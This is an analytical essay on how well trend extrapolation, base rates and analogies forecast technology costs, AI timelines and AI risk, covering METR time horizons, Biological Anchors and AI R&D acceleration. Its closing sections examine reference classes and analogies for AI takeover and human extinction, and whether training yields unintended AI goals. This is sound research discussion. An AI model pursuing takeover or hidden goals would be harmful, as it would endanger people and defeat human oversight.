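Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared model forecasts with structured surveys of experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They generated the model forecasts as if from various past years, then checked both kinds of forecast against costs in 2019. The six technologies, as listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water. Some models extrapolated costs over time, as Farmer and Lafond did. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

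The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models in their forecasts for 2030. But the longest forecasts spanned only ten years, and all six technologies belong to one sector. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Meng and colleagues don't take the result as evidence that models beat experts in all or most cases.

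Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that widespread policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates, for example, that onshore wind costs recently fell by 35 to 46 percent per doubling of deployment, two to four times the long-term rate, and says that most experts had not expected this. Farmer and Lafond's long forecasts tended to be too optimistic, so there is no standard correction to apply to a trend.

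Agreement between trend methods doesn't add much confidence either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than extrapolation over time, and that the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases.

A newer approach asks experts to describe a technology instead of forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who had experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. Seymour Fox had likewise helped Kahneman's textbook team with his knowledge of similar teams, not with his own guess. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power,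 the study's projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. But all three had become cheaper, so the study doesn't show that the method can identify a technology that won't.

### Trends that survived

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. They wanted to study technologies that improve, but their filter uses data that a forecaster in the past would not have had. The 13 include crude oil, corn, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity.

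The filter removes technologies whose early cost declines later reversed, so the measured errors are probably smaller than those a forecaster would have made at the time. Nuclear power came into commercial use in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use two years later. By 2013, solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity in the United States cost two or three times as much as at the start. Someone comparing the two in the 1950s could not have known which would end up in the sample. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of their sample, but none of those halves could include the missing 13.

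Even the original 66 technologies were chosen mainly because data existed. Of the final 53, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware, so the results apply most directly to mature industrial products. People who argue from a trend in AI have often noticed it because it was unusually steady. This selects trends in a similar way, so they should expect larger errors than the trend's past smoothness suggests.

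### Limits that bend a curve

A total cost can't keep falling exponentially if one part of it stays the same. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into turbines and the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and level off at around $35. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year, and they forecast $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

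A forecaster who looked only at the total cost of wind power could have missed that it would reach a floor. Predicted floors can also be wrong, as energy modellers have repeatedly set floors for the cost of solar power and actual costs have fallen below them. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not backtest their own global forecasts, because a test on two short data series would have been meaningless. They rely instead on earlier tests of the method on other technologies.

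Backtests also can't distinguish between two theories that fit the past equally well. Wright's law and extrapolation over time give nearly the same forecasts as long as production grows exponentially. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. When it does, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly. Under plausible assumptions about deployment, it gives a solar power cost of $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $8 from extrapolation over time.

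### Sudden jumps

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for cases where progress jumped far ahead of its trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so if a quantity that had been rising by two units a year suddenly gained 200, that counted as a hundred years. It called a jump substantial if it represented at least ten years of progress, large if it represented at least a hundred, and robust if it clearly broke from a well-formed trend.

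Researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends (32 percent). Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. They found no substantial jump in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. They also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a major competition in 2012, but they had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

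Measuring a jump in years of past progress makes it look enormous when the trend is slow. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year when a new compound raised it by about 57 kelvin, or 140 years of progress at that rate. Progress then sped up to 5.7 kelvin a year, at which the same jump would equal only ten years. A quantity that doubles every year would have to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ to make a large jump, meaning 100 years of progress at once, so the absence of large jumps in fast trends is not reassuring. The number of jumps also depends on the choice of trend line. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven substantial jumps against an exponential trend and none against a hyperbolic one.

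Smaller steps are common in electronics. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to follow capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips. They set the frontier near the top 1 percent of products and counted an advance when the frontier rose by at least 26 percent. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. A forecast from a few years of such data will be too high if those years include a step and too low if they don't.

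M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the years in which advances would happen, using 204 capabilities. A model given only the frontier's history had a Brier score of 0.0980. Advances happened in 11 percent of cases, and predicting that probability every time would have scored slightly better, at about 0.0975. Adding twenty facts about products and competing manufacturers worsened the model's score to 0.1048. A trend may thus give a usable average rate of progress without showing when the next advance will come.

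### From a measured quantity to its effects

Farmer and Lafond tested cost trends, but they also extrapolated solar energy use. Solar supplied about 0.22 percent of the world's energy and had grown by 42.5 percent a year for three decades, while total energy use grew by 2.6 percent a year. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error estimates for this projection and noted that production strays from exponential growth more readily than cost does. A similar projection made for nuclear power in 1980 would have proved far too optimistic.

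The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 30 percent a year, which Baumgärtner and Farmer use for solar, the same calculation gives a share of about 6 percent in 2027. But forecasts from experts' models have also been far too low. Baumgärtner and Farmer found climate scenarios in which the world has less solar capacity in 2040 than it has today. An accurate forecast of module prices would not have been enough to predict the use of solar power, which also depends on installation costs, interest rates and storage.

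Effects on society are even further removed from the measured trends. Penicillin was a medical breakthrough, but AI Impacts found no substantial break in the trend of American syphilis deaths when it arrived. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per weight, but there is no clear sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar, and a forecaster could not have used either series to predict how the bomb would change relations between states. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the relationship between benchmark scores and general intelligence is unclear. Backtesting the scores can't clarify that relationship, even with a longer record.

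## How much of the case for short timelines is trend extrapolation?

Forecasts of transformative AI within a few years usually start from a measured trend in either the length of the tasks that AI systems complete or the computing power used to train them. To get a date from either trend, a forecaster has to decide how far along it transformative AI lies. Forecasters with the shortest timelines also predict that AI will speed up its own development.

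### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend in task length comes from METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a computer can check. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. AI agents then attempt each task several times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks. For 29 percent of them, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

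For each AI, METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, *h* was about 12 hours, but the 80 percent time horizon was only a little over one hour.

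The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The method doesn't force the points onto a line because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. They criticise METR's horizon estimates but don't challenge the exponential growth.

### Seven months or four

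METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but later data pointed to a faster pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR enlarged its set of tasks in 2026, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limitations, one of the method's main authors mentions a sixfold rise in the nine months after the first paper, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

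In late 2025 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A working month has 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 5.1 times to reach a month. Counting from the end of 2025, this would take about 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 22 months if it doubles every 4.3 months. It would then reach a month in late 2028 or late 2027, respectively. METR's original extrapolation gave 2030.

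The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, starting from the bottom of that range would make the projected date ten months later, and starting from the top would make it fifteen months earlier.

By 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, since the set had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gives the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Modelling choices also matter more when a model is near the limit of what the tasks can measure. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. When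 METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered data showed better performance. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50 percent at a longer task length.

Such errors affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong author writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

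An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, and METR acknowledges that misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The four-month doubling time is therefore less reliable than the seven-month one, and it also comes from a shorter record.

Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution when they estimated how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Going from 5 hours to a month could be as easy as the first step or harder than the second, and the task set can't show which because its longest tasks take 30 hours.

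### From task length to transformative AI

A forecaster who trusts the trend still has to choose the task length that counts as transformative. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach three candidates, starting from 5 hours:

| Task length | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.0 | 21 months | 13 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | 35 months | 22 months |
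| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 61 months | 37 months |

At the slower rate, choosing a horizon of a year instead of a week adds more than three years to the forecast. No measurement supports one choice over another. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a guess by the AI Futures team, which wrote AI 2027, that AI could start seriously improving itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. The post also argues from first principles that a horizon of years is unnecessary, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks.

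METR's note calls speculation about such long horizons "fraught". Most work that takes months involves other people, but none of METR's tasks include repeated exchanges with a human. A three-year horizon therefore does not specify whether an AI could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

The forecaster also has to assume that the test tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it. Most jobs also involve other people and can't be graded automatically. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. AI companies can also train models on any task that can be graded automatically, so models may improve faster on those tasks than on the rest of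 a job.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

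A gap of this kind might only delay the forecast. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by sight, which puts that skill three to four years behind software at a seven-month doubling time. But it also found similar exponential growth in other domains. If judgement follows the same pattern, it will reach today's software horizons some years from now. One round of tests on judgement can't show whether it follows that pattern.

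### Biological Anchors

Before METR's trend existed, the best-known forecast of transformative AI was a 2020 report by Cotra, usually called Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and how fast the computation available for training was growing. The available amount was "effective compute", meaning raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute is *C* today, the requirement is *R* and the yearly growth factor is *g*, the wait in years is

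log(*R*/*C*) / log *g*

Cotra's forecast took the growth of compute from a measured trend, but it estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model by analogy, since nobody had trained one. She took a weighted average of several guesses, or anchors. Most started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and one from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI fell in the 2050s.

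The report also needed a first-principles premise. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that the report "acts as if" compute were the only major obstacle, which he thought was probably false. He used the report to bound the probabilities he found defensible. He put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

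Compared with newer forecasts, the central estimate looks about twenty years too late. The event itself hasn't happened, but the model's inputs can be checked against data. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, had expected 3.6. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the scale of the problem, takes 22 years at a steady 3.6 and 12 years at 10.7.

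The forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was forecast at 30 percent a year (a factor of 1.3) but was about 200 percent (a factor of 3). On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress looked like trend extrapolation but relied on an analogy. Her main source was an image-recognition study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, or improved by a factor of 1.7 a year. She lowered this rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task, and she wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. But even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low. Most of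 the error came from using progress on AlexNet's task to estimate progress at the frontier. According to Astral Codex Ten, AlexNet's task was easy, so researchers had already found most of the big savings.

Critics at the time concentrated on the comparison with the brain. That comparison may have mattered less for the date than they thought, because keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030 instead of 2043. This shows how sensitive the model is to growth rates, but it is weak evidence for 2030 because the compute requirement is still a guess.

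Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If raw compute grows as before, closing the twelve orders of magnitude would take nine years. On their scale, the leading models improved at a steady pace, equivalent to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months. They warn that extrapolating this pace ignores what drives it, so a slowdown in any of the drivers would make the forecast wrong.

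Any such figure also depends on how much compute developers used to train each model, which outsiders often have to estimate. If their estimates are too high for the newest models, they will attribute some gains from algorithms to compute, and even the sixfold figure could be too low.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the work of improving algorithms, so the rate of progress may depend on AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

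Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

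METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

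METR measured an acceleration that has already happened, but a forecast that AI will keep speeding up AI research goes beyond ordinary extrapolation because it predicts that the rate of progress will itself keep rising. Only one such rise has been recorded so far, over one year at one company, which is too little to establish a trend in acceleration. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates a different series, Anthropic's data on the automation of its research, and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. To forecast acceleration from this, he would still need a theory of how automation affects the speed of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* likewise cites "some economic models" for the prediction that years of progress could shrink to months.

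Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, spells out such a theory. Capabilities grow through training compute and better algorithms. If AI doubles the overall pace without faster growth in compute, it must have sped up algorithmic progress by more than that, and she uses a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments, which she assumes are about equally important:

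speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, though self-reports are weak evidence.

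The square root is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Tenfold labour makes algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast under Cotra's formula, but only 1.8 times as fast if labour enters as a fourth root. The acceleration compounds only if better AI adds labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation in which it does compound leads to superintelligence within a year. The deciding step in that forecast is a causal theory, as it is in the AI Futures team's own model. METR points out in its note that one parameter in that model, for how doubling times change, can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

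A forecast that the time horizon will reach a month by 2028 is mostly extrapolation, but the claim that a month-long horizon would transform the economy also needs a theory of how one would lead to the other.

### The case for bottlenecks

Critics who expect bottlenecks can accept that AI has made coding much faster. They argue that research also needs work that AI speeds up much less, such as choosing problems, judging results and waiting for large experiments. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed a strict version of this argument, in which extra code can't substitute for the other work. If researchers spent half their time on coding, even instant coding could at most double their output. If they spent four fifths of their time on it, the limit would be fivefold.

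One participant in the discussion of Kwa's analysis described a similar experience. AI let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. The argument has the same form as Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecast for wind power, where cheaper turbines can't push the total cost below the cost of everything else. But they had decades of data on both turbine costs and the other costs, while the public evidence on AI research covers mainly the part that is getting faster.

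Written out, the critics' argument has these premises:

1. AI is much better at well-specified tasks than at tasks requiring judgement (a measured record, stated).
2. The same gap holds in real research at AI companies (analogy, often unstated).
3. Faster work of one kind can't make up for slow work of another (first principles, stated).
4. AI will not close the gap soon (sometimes a trend, more often an unstated judgement).

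If Cotra's formula replaces premise 3, the limit disappears, because in that formula more labour always helps a little, even when compute for experiments is scarce. The acceleration then continues, but more slowly. If premise 4 is replaced by the view that judgement starts lower than other skills but improves as steadily, the limit lasts only a few years. Whether transformative AI is years or decades away therefore depends mainly on premise 4, which has the least evidence behind it. METR's tests support premise 1, but they measure judgement only as it stood in late 2026.

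METR's assessment of Anthropic also counts against the strictest version. Cotra calculates that AI must have multiplied research labour at least fourfold to double the pace of progress, which is impossible if AI can at most double researchers' output. Either AI already speeds up much besides coding, or it caused less of the acceleration than METR believes. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this too.

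Another year of measurements could help distinguish the two theories. If a strict bottleneck applies, progress should stay near its present pace even as coding keeps getting faster. If Cotra's compounding version is right, the pace should rise well beyond twice the old rate. A slower rise would fit either a weaker feedback effect or a gradually easing bottleneck, and the benchmark index alone wouldn't be enough to determine which.

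## What do base rates and analogies say about AI, and how well do such comparisons forecast?

A forecaster can also look at how things like AI have turned out before. To forecast timelines, they can ask how long ambitious research projects usually take. To forecast the risk of AI takeover, they can ask what happened to other animals when humans arrived, or how states have lived with nuclear weapons. Researchers have tried to derive base rates from such comparisons, but their estimates vary widely because they had to choose which cases to count. Comparison with past cases has improved forecasts in several tests, mostly on construction projects that closely resembled earlier ones.

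### A base rate for inventing AI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to forecast AI timelines from base rates. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into it and that it hasn't yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

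He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and it assumes at the outset that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counted 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of another 16 failures in a row was

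65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson considers the estimates from Laplace's rule too high. The rule implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance of doing so within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which should make no difference. The ten-year chance is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

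He therefore let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first trial. If that probability is 1/*N* and the rest of Laplace's method stays the same, the chance of success in the next *k* years after *n* failures is

*k* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *k*)

The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, for two start dates. Davidson considered 2000 as an alternative to 1956 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then.

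| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule but very little when the first-trial probability is low, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson used reference classes to choose it. He listed 11 major advances in scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years to achieve. An open mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Developments that transform work and society are rarer. Davidson assumed there had been two, presumably farming and industry, and concluded that the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1/130.

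He also checked what the method would imply for other technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If the first-trial probability were much above 1/100, the method would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions per decade. He settled on about 1/300, but called all of these arguments fairly weak and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

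The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the central estimate rises from 4 to 8 percent. If it is an increase in the computing power used to develop AI, the estimate rises to 15 percent. Both quantities were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many trials. Davidson's weighted average of all these versions was 8 percent, and plausible choices gave anything from 1 to 18 percent.

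A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong summary of the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI or to give it a probability. Davidson defends the trials as a convenience, because models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence gave similar annual chances after a few decades, within a factor of two. This answers the objection to the model's structure, but the first-trial probability is still a judgement and largely determines the result.

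As Davidson acknowledges, the model also leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the model counts six more failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6 percent, regardless of how time horizons changed in the meantime. The model is more useful for answering someone who finds AGI by 2036 obviously absurd. Davidson points out that anyone who puts the probability well below 5 percent would need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

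### Base rates for catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff drew on five reference classes to set his starting probabilities of human extinction. The table gives his average estimate for each class over the first fifty years of superhuman AI. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean multiplies the odds of the estimates together and takes a root, so it depends on their ratios.

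| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly capable species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |

(The geometric mean for AI incidents is the higher of the two because he replaced estimates of zero with the next-lowest value before computing it.)

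The class of newly capable species gets the most weight, and its estimate depends heavily on which species are counted. Half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, went extinct shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff used this undisputed fact to make three estimates. Counting humans alone gave 50 percent. He divided that by the eight species of great ape, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and got 6.25 percent. Dividing by 450 species of primate gave 0.11 percent. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 19 percent and the geometric mean is 4 percent.

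The gap is far larger for the share of resources that a newly capable species takes from others, where the arithmetic mean is 5.99 percent, about 425 times the geometric mean of 0.0141 percent. The division by apes and primates accounts for part of the gap. But even the undivided human share depends on the measure, because humans use about half of the world's land, while they and their domesticated species make up 0.016 percent of its biomass. The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the few large estimates, while a few tiny ones can pull the geometric mean close to zero. The gap comes from disagreement over whether humans are the only relevant case and what it means to control resources, so more data on extinctions or land use would not close it.

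Freitas-Groff also judged there was a 50% chance that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does. In that case AI would take almost nothing within fifty years, so this judgement halves both numbers.

No threatening invention has caused an extinction. He used a starting assumption under which the estimated risk after *n* such inventions is 0.5/(*n* + 1). A list of 81 inventions gives 0.61 percent, his lowest estimate, while a list of seven gives about 6 percent, close to his highest. Under Laplace's starting assumption, the same lists would give 1.2 and 11 percent. The result therefore depends on how many inventions someone thinks looked threatening at the time and on the choice of starting assumption, which is a mathematical convention.

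His averages for AI's share of human resources are much higher, at 16 to 26 percent, but they only partly measure takeover. They include the share of economic activity that AI could automate, though AI could do that work without controlling an equal share of resources. They also include the share of wealth or spending that governments and companies control.

Freitas-Groff concludes that the reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern, though most don't support a probability of doom above 50%. He also observes that worry about AI increases with how much weight one gives to what humans did to other animals. This may be the most useful result, since it shows which comparison a high estimate depends on.

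### What the main analogies support

The species comparison is usually an analogy rather than a count of cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could similarly come to depend on a machine superintelligence. The gorilla case shows that greater intelligence can give one species power over another, and that the stronger species can destroy the weaker unintentionally by taking over its habitat. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. An advantage in intelligence may matter only above some threshold, or in combination with something else.

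Gorillas also had no part in designing humans, whereas developers train AI systems and can test them before release. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this, but he leans slightly towards thinking that his species figures are too low for AI, because absolute intelligence probably matters as well as relative intelligence. In his data on invasive mammals, each predator that people introduced to an island raised the extinction risk of a given bird species by about 0.6 percentage points, but introduced herbivores had no such effect. The risk therefore depended on what the newcomer wanted to eat, and the analogy can't replace an argument about what AI systems will want.

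Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply that argument by comparing AI training to evolution. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that people often misread human evolution as a case of a trained system misbehaving when it met new conditions. Each person's brain learns throughout life in the world where that person grows up, so ancient and modern humans are more like two systems trained separately on different data than one system that learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to cities. If Pope is right, the modern taste for ice cream is not evidence that an AI will change its behaviour after release. It may still be true that neither ancient nor modern humans care much about spreading their genes, and Yudkowsky and Soares need only that to argue that training can produce unintended preferences.

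The industrial revolution is better evidence about timing and scale. It shows that economic growth can speed up many times over and stay fast. It does not show how often a promising technology has this effect, because the usual list of examples contains only successes. Freitas-Groff tried to include the failures and estimated a roughly 9 to 14 percent chance that a major invention proves transformative, using his own judgement of which inventions were major and which were transformative. The industrial revolution also offers no precedent for machines taking over, since people owned and directed them throughout.

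Nuclear weapons are the precedent people usually cite for the danger of AI. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has compared the two because everyone would lose in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. The comparison supports the claims that rival states can share an interest in restraint and that scientists can go from learning that something is possible to building it within a few years, even if it could kill much of humanity. But a bomb has no goals, and someone has to decide to use it. States also give up less by limiting weapons they hope never to use than they would by limiting a technology that is profitable in most industries.

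The nuclear case does not supply a usable base rate either. One estimate that Freitas-Groff cites puts the chance that nuclear war ends civilisation for good at 1 in 2 million per year, or about 1 in 40,000 over fifty years. No such war has occurred, so the estimate comes from modelling rather than from counting past cases. He thinks figures of this kind are probably too low for AI, because an agent pursuing a goal could be more thorough than an accident.

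### The case against AI analogies

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, has argued that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they debate AI risk. He accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea or convey a mental picture, but he considers them weak evidence until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the opposite conclusion.

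One of Barnett's examples is Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its keeper's face as an adult. He asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a kind upbringing might not be enough to make an animal safe. But the fact that chimpanzees are more frightening than golden retrievers is no reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee.

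Defenders replied that the interview in which Cotra used the chimpanzee analogy also discussed comparing AI to a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that this was a weak alternative because informed optimists don't think of AI that way. Others said that analogies quickly show where two people disagree, and suggested that writers present each one alongside a plausible alternative and explain their choice. This would address much of Barnett's complaint about how analogies are selected.

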